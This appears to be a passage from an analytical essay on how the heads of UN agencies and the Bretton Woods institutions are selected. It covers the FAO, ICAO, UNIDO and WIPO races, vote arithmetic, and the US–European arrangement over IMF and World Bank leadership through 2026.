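China's public reply dealt mainly with Qu's independence and China's right to compete. When the United States asked in April how members could be sure he would not take orders from Beijing, Qu answered that he was a scientist and "not a typical Chinese official", and he promised to resign as vice minister if he won. *The world deserves a Chinese FAO director-general* (2019), published by the state broadcaster CGTN in response to Foreign Policy, argued that Chinese leadership of UN agencies followed naturally from the country's growing share of the world economy and its contributions to the UN. That argument is a fair answer to the complaint that China wants such posts at all, though it would also favour an American at the FAO, since the United States was its largest donor. It does not answer the allegations about debts and threats.

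### Re-election in 2023 and the open race for 2027

By 2023 Western governments had serious complaints about Qu, mostly over the war in Ukraine and his resistance to an outside inspection. Yet 19FortyFive, an American commentary site, noted that nominations closed on 28 February with no other candidate. Qu won 168 of 182 votes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese head of UN’s Food and Agriculture Organisation re-elected*.

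His critics may have concluded that they lacked the votes to defeat him. In 2022 Western states had found 80 sponsors for a Council decision that condemned Russia's aggression and that China opposed. Sponsoring such a decision is easier than voting out an incumbent, and even 80 votes would have fallen short of the 92 needed in 2023.

Qu won 92 percent of the vote, and Bogdan-Martin won a similar 95 percent three years later. Neither result shows that members thought the incumbent had done well, because a delegation that disliked the sole candidate could only withhold its vote, and few governments bother to do that.

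Runde reported in December 2024 that Qu wanted to lengthen the director-general's term to five years and apply the change to himself. The election is still due in June 2027, near the end of his second four-year term, so he evidently did not get the extension.

Three EU countries now have candidates for FAO director-general, a post no European has held since 1975. Ireland's is Phil Hogan, Spain's is its agriculture minister, Luis Planas, and Italy's is Maurizio Martina, a deputy director-general of the FAO. Cyprus tried and failed to get the member states to agree on one candidate while it held the rotating presidency of the EU Council. Ireland took over the presidency in July 2026 and has stayed neutral because Hogan is running. The Irish Times reported that an EU decision was unlikely in 2026 and might never come.

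According to Infobae, Spain has proposed that the weaker European candidates withdraw after the first ballot if the EU cannot agree on one candidate beforehand. This is risky because the plan would commit the candidates but not the delegations that had voted for them. Suppose 190 members vote, so that 96 votes win, and three Europeans get 45, 35 and 25 votes while one outsider gets 85. If the two weaker Europeans withdraw, the remaining one needs 51 of their 60 votes to win. If 11 of those 60 delegations prefer the outsider, the outsider wins, even though the Europeans together had 105 votes on the first ballot.

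Turkey's candidate is Mehmet Mehdi Eker, a former agriculture minister, and Spanish officials count a Ugandan in the race as well as the Angolan. None of these candidacies was official before the nomination period, which was due to open in late November 2026. For the 2019 election, FAO agreed to circulate the nominations one week after the deadline (FAO 2019), which fell at the end of February. If it does the same this time, the official list will not appear until early 2027. In early December 2026, the known candidates were therefore those whom governments had announced or mentioned to the press.

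### How the campaigns compare

An early start seems to help only if a government knows whom it supports. Moley gave his instructions five months before the 2019 vote, but his own colleagues disagreed about the candidate, and the US ambassador to the Rome agencies arrived only weeks before the election. India withdrew Chand after he had campaigned for months. For the 2027 election, Spain began its campaign a year ahead because of its narrow defeat in 2011. Eker began campaigning at an FAO Council session in June 2026 and soon talked with representatives of about 40 countries, according to Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper.

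The slowest method is to build a career inside the agency. Zhao and Bogdan-Martin both rose this way, and Martina is trying it now. Delegates can judge such candidates on work they have seen, and the sponsoring government can spend less on introducing them. But the government has to plan years ahead, and an official who has long served many members may be less willing to take instructions from home.

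A bloc's endorsement counts for less than the bloc's size suggests. The EU had 28 members in June 2019, so at least 43 of Geslain-Lanéelle's 71 votes came from outside it. Institut Montaigne's commentary nevertheless blamed European disunity for the result, which would make sense if some member states had quietly voted for someone else. The G77 has more than 130 members and Qu got 108 votes, so more than 20 G77 members must have ignored its endorsement or not voted. An endorsement probably helps most by discouraging rival candidates from within the bloc.

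The effect of aid and investment is harder to assess, because countries that receive Chinese money also have other reasons to favour a Chinese candidate. According to an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, China lobbied with particular success among countries that had recently received its investment and support. Some may have feared losing money. Others may have trusted a government that had already built things for them, or wanted an agriculture agency led by someone from a country that had recently escaped mass poverty.

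Vote trading, in which governments exchange support in different elections, is harder to trace than aid. Nature complained in 2019 of "behind-the-scenes bargaining", but the press accounts of the race describe no specific swap. A trade between two foreign ministries would need no money and perhaps no written record, so the lack of reported swaps is only weak evidence that none took place.

Travel and in-person lobbying are easier to see. France and the EU sent many staff to Rome to campaign for Geslain-Lanéelle, according to Chadwick's FAO source. Georgia's ambassador to the UN ran Kirvalidze's campaign from New York, and European diplomats said other Georgian officials were mostly absent from Rome, where American advisers from outside government did much of the campaigning. An American source told the South China Morning Post that China had done "so little to campaign", but the European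 diplomat who spoke to AFP called its campaign aggressive. Both could be right if Beijing worked mainly through its embassies and contacts with capitals, which diplomats in Rome would not have seen.

### Why a candidate won

The wider the margin of an election, the more votes an explanation has to account for. In 2011, Moratinos would have won if three delegations had switched to him from Graziano da Silva, so even a minor influence might have decided the result. In 2022, Ismailov would have needed 58 switches to win. In 2019, Qu would have missed a first-ballot majority if 13 of his voters had gone elsewhere, but the most detailed allegation concerns only one country. The unnamed diplomats may have known of a dozen more cases, but what is on the public record is far from enough to explain his win.

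People who worked on a losing campaign also have reasons to favor one explanation of the loss. American officials who blamed Chinese pressure for the 2019 defeat were excusing their own side. Others blamed Moley and the administration, perhaps because they had argued for the French candidate and lost. Lynch and Gramer reported both explanations, which are compatible. Their investigation supports each as a possible cause but does not show how much either mattered.

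Delegates' public statements don't help much either. The Record reported in 2022 that very few delegates openly discuss whom they support or why, and a delegate who took an inducement would be unlikely to disclose it.

Researchers could learn more by comparing the results with what they would expect without pressure. Collett's remark about 30 countries is a rough version of this, since he used ordinary UN votes to estimate how many members Russia could normally count on, then looked at how far it fell short. A similar estimate for China before June 2019 might show whether Qu did better than China's usual support predicts. It would be even more informative to find out whether China's debt cancellations, and the dues its friends paid off, rose in the months before the FAO vote and fell back afterwards.

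## Selections at ICAO, UNIDO and WIPO, where a council votes first

A candidate needs the votes of about 96 governments to lead the FAO, but only 21 to lead ICAO, where the Council alone chooses. At UNIDO and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a board or committee of several dozen states nominates one person, and the full membership then decides whether to appoint them. WIPO runs the systems through which inventors and companies apply for patents and trademarks in many countries at once.

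### ICAO and the bare majority of 2015

In March 2015 the ICAO Council chose Fang Liu of China to succeed Raymond Benjamin of France as secretary general. She defeated candidates from Australia, India and the United Arab Emirates (Reuters, *ICAO gets Chinese veteran as secretary general*, 2015). She won in the first round of a secret ballot (ULC, Poland's civil aviation authority, *The Council of ICAO appointed the new Secretary General of ICAO*, 2015). According to China Daily (2015), she received 19 of 36 votes, the smallest possible majority.

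Liu would still have won by two votes if all 17 other members had voted for the same person, so her opponents did not lose because they were divided. But if one supporter had deserted her, she would have lacked a majority, and the others could have united behind one of her rivals in a second round.

When one vote matters this much, almost any explanation could be right. Liu had run ICAO's Bureau of Administration and Services since 2007, so the Council knew her work. ICAO's *Dr. Fang Liu of China Becomes First-Ever Woman Appointed Secretary General* (2015) notes that only one earlier secretary general had come from the Asia-Pacific region, but that would also have helped the Indian and Australian candidates. China had a particular interest in the agency because of Taiwan, which has a major airport but no seat at ICAO. A Chinese promise to one government could have decided the vote, but the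 result of the secret ballot is equally consistent with no promise.

The Council gave Liu a second term by acclamation in March 2018, according to ICAO (2018). Acclamation produces no vote totals, so outsiders learn even less from it than from an unopposed election at the FAO.

In 2021 the Council replaced her with Juan Carlos Salazar, who had led Colombia's civil aviation authority since 2018. APA's *ICAO appoints new secretary general* quotes ICAO as citing his experience of running complex organizations and his knowledge of aviation law. Those reasons explain why he was qualified, but not why the members preferred him to the other candidates. Liu had already served the two terms that ICAO custom allows, so Salazar's appointment was not a vote against her.

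The ICAO Council reappointed Salazar in March 2024, and his second term began that August (ICAO, *Sr. Juan Carlos Salazar*, 2025). In Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Council has appointed Secretary General Salazar for a second term*, Council president Salvatore Sciacchitano praised his reforms. By custom, the post will be open again from August 2027. The Council decided in March in 2015, 2018 and 2024, so it will probably choose his successor in March 2027. No government appeared to have announced a candidate by early December 2026.

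The Council that makes that choice has just grown from 36 to 40 members under an amendment to ICAO's founding convention, and in November 2026 the Assembly filled the new seats with Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Turkey, according to Thome (2026), in *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council*. This Council will sit until 2028 and includes China, the United States and every other member of the G7, but not Russia.

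Ukraine's infrastructure ministry told the news agency Interfax-Ukraine that Russia had not stood for the new seats because of pressure from Ukraine, the United States and European governments. The ministry has an obvious reason to exaggerate its part. Whatever the cause, Russia will have no vote on the next secretary general. Under a council system, states can fight over who votes long before anyone becomes a candidate. At the FAO, a government can hardly keep a rival from voting, because every member has a vote unless it has fallen too far behind on its dues.

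### UNIDO after the Western departures

Several rich countries gave up their votes at UNIDO by leaving. Canada and the United States left in the 1990s, Britain in 2012, and France in 2014. In June 2013, the members chose Li Yong, a Chinese vice minister of finance, to lead the agency.

The Western countries' departure removed some capable opponents, but that alone does not show that they gave China the post. The United States could still press other governments from outside, although it had no delegation on the Board and less reason to care who won.

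The US withdrawal probably had little effect on the votes. UNIDO's constitution divides the Board's 53 seats among groups of countries: 33 for states mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, 15 for Western Europe and other industrialized market economies, and 5 for Eastern Europe. After the United States left, the industrialized group kept its 15 votes as long as 15 of its remaining members wanted to serve. Even with the United States as a member, those 15 could not have stopped a candidate on whom the 33 agreed, since a majority of the Board is 27.

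The departures also made the post less valuable, because a head with a smaller budget has fewer projects and jobs to hand out. But the largest remaining contributors matter more. If members that pay 30 percent of the dues leave and the budget shrinks by that amount, the share of a member that paid 5 percent rises to about 7 percent, even though its payments stay the same. The departures might therefore have made the post easier to win, but they would have done so for every ambitious member that stayed.

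Germany took advantage of this in 2021. On 12 July the Board recommended Gerd Müller, the German development minister (UNIS Vienna, 2021). *Minister Müller proposed as new Director General of UNIDO* (BMZ, 2021), a release from his own ministry, stated that the EU and all 27 members supported him and that no candidate from an industrialized country had been proposed before. The full membership confirmed the choice on 30 November (UNIDO, 2021).

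The United States, Britain and France were still outside UNIDO when Müller won, so their absence did not guarantee a Chinese head. But this is only weak evidence about how hard the post is to win, because Müller did not have to defeat an incumbent. Li had served eight years, the most the constitution's two-term limit allows, as Vindobona's *Who Is the New UNIDO Director-General Dr. Gerd Müller?* explains. Other members may also have felt it was another region's turn.

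European unity helped Müller but could not elect him on its own. Even with the votes of all 20 members from the industrialized and Eastern European groups, he would have needed seven more if the full Board voted. The EU had been much less united two years earlier at the FAO.

UNIDO's members "unanimously reappointed" Müller in 2025, according to IVECF's *Mr. Gerd Müller*. Having a German in charge has not guaranteed UNIDO's presence in Germany. In March 2026, Table.Media asked him in *3 questions for* about the possible closure of the agency's offices there.

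### Leaving, threatening to leave and not paying

A government that threatens to leave an agency gives the other members a choice between making a concession and accepting a smaller budget. The threat works best if the agency needs the money and the other members believe the government would manage well outside. Stone's model treats this attractive alternative to membership as a source of power. Once the government leaves and stops paying, it loses both the threat and its vote, and can bargain only by offering to return.

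A government loses less influence by paying late. It keeps its seat while the secretariat worries about money, though it can lose its vote if it owes too much. In March 2020, Lam and Fung listed late payments and arrears among the things that hurt the American image in the UN, and noted that the Trump administration had proposed halving US contributions to the World Health Organization (WHO). Godement (2020), in *China and the UN System*, accused China of also using "budgetary levers", in its case to block peacekeeping operations that include work on human rights.

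Since then the United States has left the WHO. In January 2026 it also announced its withdrawal from 66 other international bodies, about half of them in the UN system but none of them a specialized agency. The WHO has cut thousands of posts and dismissed about 1,200 people, according to Blick's *Cinq prétendants au moins pour diriger l'OMS dès août 2027*. Losses on this scale would make any secretariat take a similar threat seriously, but they do not show whether the remaining members changed any policy to win the Americans back.

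The departure has also moved China up the list of contributors. On the UN scale for 2025 to 2027, which the WHO follows closely, the United States pays 22 percent and China 20 percent. Without the American share, China's rises to about 26 percent of the total. Blick reports that China is now the WHO's main funder and has recently joined its Executive Board. In January 2027 the board will narrow the candidates for director-general to three, and the full Assembly will elect one of them in May.

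At least five people had declared by the deadline, from Belgium, Spain, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Indonesia. Some observers favoured the Indonesian health minister, Budi Gunadi Sadikin. The EU had no common candidate, and the two Europeans were running against each other. Because no candidate was Chinese or American, China's extra influence could affect the result only through its support for another country's candidate. If Budi wins, it will be hard to say how much China's support helped, because he was a strong candidate anyway.

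Withholding dues would achieve much less at WIPO, which gets more than 90% of its income from applicants' fees. The countries whose companies file the most applications have the financial influence there. China is one of them, and Lam and Fung put its share of the world's patent applications in 2018 at almost half.

### WIPO and the campaign against Wang Binying

That share was a reasonable argument for a Chinese head of WIPO. The United States and the EU had a counterargument, that China did too little to protect other people's intellectual property. When the post came open in 2020, China nominated Wang Binying, a deputy director general who had worked at the agency for many years. Singapore nominated Daren Tang, the head of its intellectual property office.

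The United States had lost the FAO race nine months earlier and now organized itself differently. Lam and Fung write that the State Department created a special envoy for "countering the malign influences of the PRC and others in the U.N. system", and that Washington was reportedly running a diplomatic campaign for its preferred candidate. There was also a public campaign. Godement mentions one writer who compared China at WIPO to "a fox in the henhouse".

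On 4 March, Tang beat Wang by 55 votes to 28 in a secret ballot of WIPO's Coordination Committee. The full membership appointed him two months later. Godement called the result a crushing defeat and wrote that few had expected it to be so clear. On the eve of the vote, Lam and Fung had doubted that the envoy could do much, because the State Department's bureau for international organizations was short of staff and had low morale.

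Washington's choice of a third-country candidate probably mattered. Tang gave opponents of the Chinese candidate one person to support, whereas the Western field at the FAO had been split. His country, a small Asian state, had good relations with both powers, so a delegation could vote for him without seeming to take the American side. That helped while the United States owed money to the UN and was leaving parts of it. In exchange, Washington had to accept a head who was not American and owed his victory to dozens of governments. Backing a third-country candidate is a good way to keep a rival out of a post, but it gives the sponsor much less hope of controlling the agency afterwards.

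Each side accused the other of improper pressure. Lam and Fung repeated reports that China was offering investment and jobs in return for votes, and Chinese diplomats complained that the United States was pressing smaller countries to abandon Wang. As at the FAO, the accusations came mostly from governments with an interest in the result. If China did offer inducements on a large scale, either they did not work or American pressure offset them. Wang got a third of the votes and would have needed 14 of Tang's supporters to switch to him to win.

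WIPO is the clearest case of an organized campaign against a Chinese candidate, but it does not establish that the campaign worked, because many committee members had their own reasons to vote for Tang. Some rely on patents and shared the American worries about China. Others may have thought that four Chinese-led agencies were enough, since no other country led more than one. To measure the campaign's effect, a researcher would need to know how the delegations planned to vote before it started.

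### Are small electorates cheaper, quieter or easier to block?

Four contested elections for which the vote totals are public show how differently the majorities can turn out.

| Selection | Votes | Majority | Winner's total | Votes the winner could spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO 2015, Council | 36 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| WIPO 2020, committee | 83 | 42 | 55 | 13 |
| FAO 2019, all members | 191 | 96 | 108 | 12 |
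| ITU 2022, all members | 164 | 83 | 139 | 56 |

Each vote counts for more in a small electorate, whether a campaigner wins it honestly or not. Lam and Fung report a claim by US officials that China threatened to cut off key exports from Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay if they did not support Qu Dongyu at the FAO. The claim comes from the losing side and may be wrong, but all three countries now sit on the ICAO Council, where such a threat would cover 7.5 percent of the votes, compared with 1.6 percent of those cast at the FAO in 2019.

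Candidates also have to discount the promises of votes they receive. In the 2025 selection at UN Tourism, a UN agency in Madrid, 18 votes from the 35-member executive council were enough. Gloria Guevara of Mexico said that she had verbal support from more than 18 members and hoped for 25, according to El Quintana Roo's *La mexicana Gloria Guevara, uno de los seis candidatos*. She lost to Shaikha Al Nowais of the United Arab Emirates. Guevara may have exaggerated to attract undecided governments. If she didn't, several governments broke their word, even in an electorate small enough for a candidate to visit every capital.

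Small electorates can still have loud campaigns. The WIPO committee had fewer than half as many voters as the FAO, and its campaign was at least as loud. Whether a great power decides to make a public issue of the race seems to matter more than the size of the electorate.

Powerful council members can also discourage candidates before any vote. The race for UN secretary-general is an extreme case, because the Security Council must recommend a candidate and each of its five permanent members has a veto. Four people were running in April 2026, compared with 13 in the 2016 race, according to Africanews' *Senegal's ex-president Macky Sall auditions this week for UN top job* (2026). Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group told the outlet that in 2016 "there was no real cost associated with losing". He thought governments now feared the damage if their candidate offended Washington or Beijing.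 This pressure is hard to document because nobody keeps a list of people who decided not to run.

Blocking a candidate is easier in a council, mostly because it takes fewer votes. Twenty of the ICAO council's 40 members can now deny a candidate a majority, whereas it would have taken 96 of the 191 voters at FAO in 2019. Where a board nominates and the members appoint, opponents can defeat the candidate in the board or persuade the full membership to refuse. The second option is of limited use, because the membership considers only one name and refusing it would mean starting again with no obvious successor.

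None of these agencies gives the United States or China a formal veto over the choice of head, so each country must build a majority. The WIPO vote suggests that a coalition can do this by backing one acceptable candidate. The 2015 ICAO vote suggests that a Chinese candidate with a long career in the agency can also do it, by the narrowest margin. But such a career is not enough, since Wang had one and lost, while Salazar and Müller came from national governments and won.

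These cases are too few to support a general rule about councils. Chinese candidates won at UNIDO in 2013 and ICAO in 2015 and lost at WIPO in 2020. Treating the three races as independent trials gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 9 to 99 percent for the true success rate. Reappointments add little evidence, because incumbents rarely face opponents.

The order of events is another problem, because China's council victories came before the United States began to fight these elections in earnest, and its defeat at WIPO came afterwards. The FAO and WIPO races both took place during the American effort and had opposite results, but they differed in the size of the electorate, the number of Western-backed candidates, the subject of the agency and the time Washington had to prepare, so two races are too few to show which difference explains the results.

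Term limits explain more of the change in leadership since 2020 than any campaign does. Three of the four agencies that Chinese nationals led in early 2020 (ICAO, UNIDO and the ITU) had new heads by January 2023, each after its Chinese head had served two terms. Washington and Brussels still had to find candidates who could win the open posts, but did not have to defeat an incumbent.

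## How the United States and Europe fill the top posts at the IMF and World Bank

All fourteen World Bank presidents since 1946 have been American citizens, and every IMF managing director has been European. Neither institution's charter requires this. Under an informal agreement, the United States and European governments support each other's nominees. The United States has never had to campaign as hard for the World Bank presidency as it did in 2020 to keep a Chinese candidate out of the top post at WIPO.

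### Where the agreement came from

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Selecting the World Bank President* (2023), the agreement reflects the balance of power at the end of the Second World War. The United States was then the only country with capital to spare, and the Bank would have to raise the money for its loans on American financial markets, so American officials wanted an American in charge. Fred Vinson, the Treasury secretary, thought it would be "impracticable" for US citizens to head both bodies, so the top IMF post went to a non-American. His reasoning does not explain why the IMF's head has always been a European. Presumably the Europeans held most of the remaining money and votes.

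The World Bank no longer depends on American markets, but the custom has survived. The Asian Development Bank has a similar custom, under which Japan's finance ministry nominates a Japanese citizen as president.

Each side has tried to limit the other's choice, but in the two cases described here only the United States got a candidate replaced. In 2000 the US Treasury threatened to oppose Caio Koch-Weser, the Europeans' first choice for the IMF, and they nominated Horst Köhler instead (Weiss 2019, *A New Director for the International Monetary Fund*). In 2005 the leaders of France and Germany objected to Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, as president of the Bank, but decided not to fight his nomination. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank*, Europeans asked for a new post of deputy president, to be filled by a European.

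### What the votes allow

World Bank members get votes in proportion to their shares, plus a small, equal number of basic votes each. The figures below are for the Bank's main lending arm on 16 April 2026 and come from the World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries*. The EU figure is the sum of its members' votes.

| Shareholder | Votes | Percent of total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 466,319 | 15.98 |
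| The 27 EU members together | 658,154 | 22.55 |
| Japan | 200,742 | 6.88 |
| China | 167,716 | 5.75 |
| United Kingdom | 109,468 | 3.75 |
| India | 86,032 | 2.95 |
| All 189 members | 2,918,202 | 100 |

Amending the World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* requires the consent of three-fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the votes. That means 114 members with at least 2,480,472 votes. If every member except the United States agreed, they would have only 2,451,883 votes, or 84.02 percent. The United States is the only member that can block an amendment alone. The EU countries could block one if they all voted together, but China, India, Russia, Brazil and South Africa, with a combined 14.4 percent, would fall just short.

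The IMF's legal department lists the same two conditions for amending the Fund's charter, so at least 115 of its 191 members must agree. The United States held 16.52 percent of the votes in 2020, according to *IMF and World Bank decision-making and governance* (2020) by the Bretton Woods Project, a British campaign group. Members also need 85 percent to change quotas, the financial stakes that determine most of the votes, according to the charter text published by Justice Canada. The original charter, reproduced by govinfo, the US government's publications service, set that threshold at 80 percent, so a member would have needed more than 20 percent to block a change. The higher threshold has let the United States reduce its stake without losing its veto.

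This veto does not cover the choice of a head, which needs only a simple majority. If all the votes at the Bank were cast, a candidate would need 1,459,102, and the United States has less than a third of that. The EU and Britain hold another 26 percent of all votes, and adding Japan and Canada brings the total, including the United States, to 51.6 percent.

A candidate whom the United States, the EU and Britain all opposed could still win, but only with 87 percent of the remaining votes, including some from rich countries such as Japan. If the Europeans sided with the developing countries instead, the United States could not get its nominee elected. The United States therefore depends on European support to fill the top post at the World Bank, and in return it backs a European at the IMF. In practice, the votes don't divide this neatly, because smaller members share an executive director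 who casts their votes as a block, and some European countries share one with countries outside Europe.

### The selections since 2011

Reformers have long tried to open up these appointments. In 2001 two working groups, one at each institution, called for clear criteria, timely information about candidates and a transparent process. The executive directors endorsed the groups' report but never formally implemented it. In 2011 the Bank's directors adopted a procedure with qualification criteria, a nomination period and interviews. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics complained that the criteria left out development experience and that the directors would still decide by consensus instead of a public vote.

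The IMF post came open first that year, when a scandal forced out Dominique Strauss-Kahn of France. Christine Lagarde, the French finance minister, ran against Agustín Carstens, the governor of Mexico's central bank. Weiss names Carstens and Tharman Shanmugaratnam, then Singapore's finance minister, as potential candidates whom people thought especially well qualified. Neither could win enough support from other non-European countries, even in his own region. Lagarde won, becoming the second French head of the IMF in a row. The directors met behind closed doors, so outsiders cannot tell how much of her win was due to European strength and how much to division among other countries.

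The Bank's first race with several candidates was in 2012. President Obama nominated Jim Yong Kim, a physician and anthropologist who was president of Dartmouth College. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Selecting the World Bank President* (2012), he faced Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, Nigeria's finance minister, and José Antonio Ocampo, a former Colombian finance minister who was a professor at Columbia University. Both rivals had run their countries' public finances and Kim had not, so the race was a fair test of whether the new procedure would put merit above nationality. Kim won. The Bank's announcement said the nominees had received support from different member countries, so this was the first time the choice of president was not unanimous. Some directors may still have preferred Kim for his background in global health.

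No American nominee has faced such a contest since. Kim resigned in early 2019, three years before his second term ended, to join a private equity fund. The Congressional Research Service's *Selecting the World Bank President* (2019) reported that David Malpass, a senior US Treasury official, was the only candidate five weeks before nominations closed. The procedure allowed for three finalists, but the Board had fewer than three to interview.

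Europe had to fill the IMF post a few months later, when Lagarde left for the European Central Bank. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said at once that it was "in the interests of Europe to keep the leadership at the IMF". EU finance ministers agreed to put up a single candidate and negotiated for a month over who it should be. EU governments then voted, and Kristalina Georgieva, a Bulgarian economist who was then second in command at the World Bank, beat Jeroen Dijsselbloem, a former Dutch finance minister. The vote was probably the only real contest for the post, and governments outside the EU could not take part in it.

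The search shows how much a nationality rule can narrow the field. Many people discussed Mark Carney, the governor of the Bank of England, as a candidate. He had Canadian, British and Irish citizenship, but some thought he was not European enough. One European finance minister admitted in private that there was no "tried and tested European all-rounder". Georgieva had no experience in monetary policy or the financial sector. She had also turned 65 the year before, and the IMF's by-laws barred appointing anyone over that age, but the members removed the limit and she got the job.

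In 2023 Malpass resigned a year early, after criticism of his comments on climate change. President Biden nominated Ajay Banga, a former head of MasterCard. The Board had "strongly encouraged" governments to nominate women, but he was the only nominee. Georgieva was also unopposed when she won a second term in 2024, although three years earlier she had been accused of pressing World Bank staff to change data in China's favour. The support of EU finance ministers a month earlier had practically guaranteed the result, according to the Czech news channel ČT24's *Mezinárodní měnový fond znovu povede Bulharka Georgievová, neměla protikandidáta*.

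The 2011 reforms led to one contested race at the Bank, followed by a series of single nominations. Governments may have concluded from Kim's win that even a strong rival to the US nominee would lose, or they may have been content with Malpass and Banga. But the FAO attracted several candidates whenever its incumbent had to step down, which suggests that governments will compete for a post when they think they have a chance.

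### The posts just below the top

The IMF's first deputy managing director is by custom an American. The managing director formally makes the appointment, but the US government usually chooses the person. The first deputy can also run the Fund when the top job is empty, as David Lipton was to do after Lagarde announced her departure in 2019, until the directors chose her successor.

China now has reserved posts too. The IMF created another deputy position in 2011, and Chinese citizens have held it ever since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). Since 2024, a Chinese citizen has also been one of the World Bank's managing directors, responsible for administration. Bo Li's term as IMF deputy was due to end on 30 November 2026, and Georgieva proposed that Liao Min, China's vice minister of finance, replace him from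 1 December, according to Fakti.bg's *Kristalina Georgieva replaces deputy at IMF*.

Liao would move almost directly from a government to a post in which he must not take its instructions. Critics could fairly ask how independent he will be, but they should ask the same about an American whom Washington has selected. So far the members have dealt with China's growing weight by reserving a post for it too, rather than by opening the top jobs to competition.

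### What Washington has demanded since 2025

The second Trump administration has made demands of the IMF and World Bank more openly than its predecessors did. In April 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would use its power to "push" them in a new direction, according to Axios' *Bessent demands fixes at IMF and World Bank* (2025). He thought they had drifted into vanity projects such as work on climate change. Reuters' *US Treasury's Bessent urges IMF, World Bank to refocus on core missions* (2025) reported that he offered American cooperation "so long as they can stay true to their missions". In October 2025, he said they should spend less on gender issues and that China should stop receiving development loans.

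By then the IMF was already merging its climate and gender units into one that dealt with macro-financial and structural policies, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank To Scale Back Aid to China* (The New York Sun, 2025). In April 2026 AFP (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that the two institutions were moving forward in a "constructive way". If the IMF merged the units to satisfy Washington, the United States got what it wanted without holding the top post, which a European held.

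The clearest public sign of influence over an American head came in September 2026, when Bessent told a House committee that "we have made it clear" to Banga that nuclear energy was a priority, and that Banga "has adopted this as a priority", according to Prokerala's *Ajay Banga makes nuclear energy World Bank priority*. Ministers seldom describe their dealings with an agency head so frankly, but Bessent had a reason to claim credit because he was speaking to the lawmakers who control his funding. Banga may have favoured nuclear power already, and the Bank's directors still have to approve any loan.

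The end of World Bank lending to China is a more doubtful case of capture. In mid-2026 the Bank and China agreed on a plan that caps new loans at $2 billion and, in principle, ends them by 2031. Washington had pressed for this since Trump's first term. But annual lending had already fallen by almost 70 percent, from $2.42 billion in 2017 to $750 million in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times' *World Bank confirms plan to phase out China lending by 2031*. In 2018 the members had also agreed to limit loans to countries above a certain income, which China had exceeded for two years. American pressure may have sped up a change that the Bank's own rules already favoured, which counts as ordinary influence under the test of capture.

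Bessent has not gotten everything he asked for. In a statement for the annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026, he called on the Bank to "formally retire" its ban on financing oil and gas extraction, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*. The ban was still in place even though the Bank had an American president and the United States held the largest block of votes. He also warned the IMF that it must speak out on exchange rates and other countries' non-market policies "or risk being sidelined". *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that he complained in the same statement about the cost of the two boards.

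The United States made these demands without a strong presence on the boards. In June 2026 it had no Senate-confirmed representative at either institution, and Treasury civil servants were filling the seats. Much of the pressure seems to come directly from the Treasury secretary.

### Money, legitimacy and rival lenders

Vinson argued that the Bank needed an American president so that the people who lent it money would trust it. Today the Bank's finances do not seem to depend on the president's nationality, since the Asian and Inter-American development banks borrow under Japanese and Latin American presidents.

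The argument is stronger for governments, especially the US Congress, which must approve increases in the American contribution. Bessent said in October 2026 that he was still seeking its approval for the latest increase in IMF quotas. An American head might reassure sceptical lawmakers, but Weiss credits Lagarde, a Frenchwoman, with getting Congress to pass an earlier increase that had stalled for years. The argument from money would also support a bigger role for China, now the fifth-largest donor to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. The Congressional Research Service notes that China has been willing to pay more even when this gains it few or no votes.

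Critics reply that the division of posts no longer fits the world economy. According to Weiss, developing and emerging countries produce half of global output, up from a quarter in 1990. China alone produced 17.7 percent in 2024, but it has less than 6 percent of the votes at the Bank. Critics also object that the institutions urge good governance on borrowers while choosing their own heads by nationality in closed meetings. Three former chief economists of the Bank called this hypocritical and warned that it destroys trust.

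Changing the distribution of votes would be difficult without American consent. Basic votes make up only 5.5 percent of the total, and the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank shareholding review must deliver a better deal for African governments* (2025) argues that even doubling or tripling that share would leave most votes tied to capital. If members kept their present shareholdings, doubling the share would still reduce the American vote to about 15.1 percent, and tripling it would reduce the vote to about 14.2 percent, which is too low to block an amendment. But the charter fixes the share of basic votes, so the United States could veto either change.

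The next chance to shift IMF votes between countries is a review due in 2028. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, expect governments to see the outcome as illegitimate if it does not raise the shares of large members such as India and China. They name American and Japanese reluctance to give China a larger role as the main obstacle. Bessent has said that any future realignment should follow members' relative position in the world economy. The United States and China both have too few votes relative to their output, so a formula based on output would probably take votes from Europe and weaken its claim to the IMF's top post.

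Dissatisfied members can also set up their own lender. China led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016, and many observers think its small share of votes at the older institutions was one reason. Representation at the new bank is also unequal. China has 26.4 percent of the votes, a larger share than the United States has at the World Bank, and the bank's first president was Chinese. In 2023 its Canadian head of communications resigned, alleging that the Chinese Communist Party dominated the organization, and Canada later suspended its participation. Still, a rival lender gives borrowers a choice, and it makes Bessent's threat to sideline the IMF a little riskier for Washington, since others could fill the gap.

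### Reserved posts and contested posts

Weighted voting allows real contests for the top post. The African Development Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank both weight votes by capital, as the World Bank does. Eight candidates ran for the African Development Bank's presidency in 2015, and Akinwumi Adesina of Nigeria won with 58 percent of the shareholders' votes. Five ran at the Inter-American Development Bank in November 2022, and Ilan Goldfajn of Brazil won. The World Bank differs because its largest shareholders have agreed on the result in advance.

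A reserved post takes much less campaigning to win. The sponsor need not visit a hundred capitals or offer them anything, and the World Bank races have produced nothing like the allegations of debt relief and threats that followed the 2019 FAO election. But the agreement between the United States and Europe is itself an exchange of votes, and it has been public knowledge for decades, whereas people can only guess whether two foreign ministries traded support at the FAO or the ITU.

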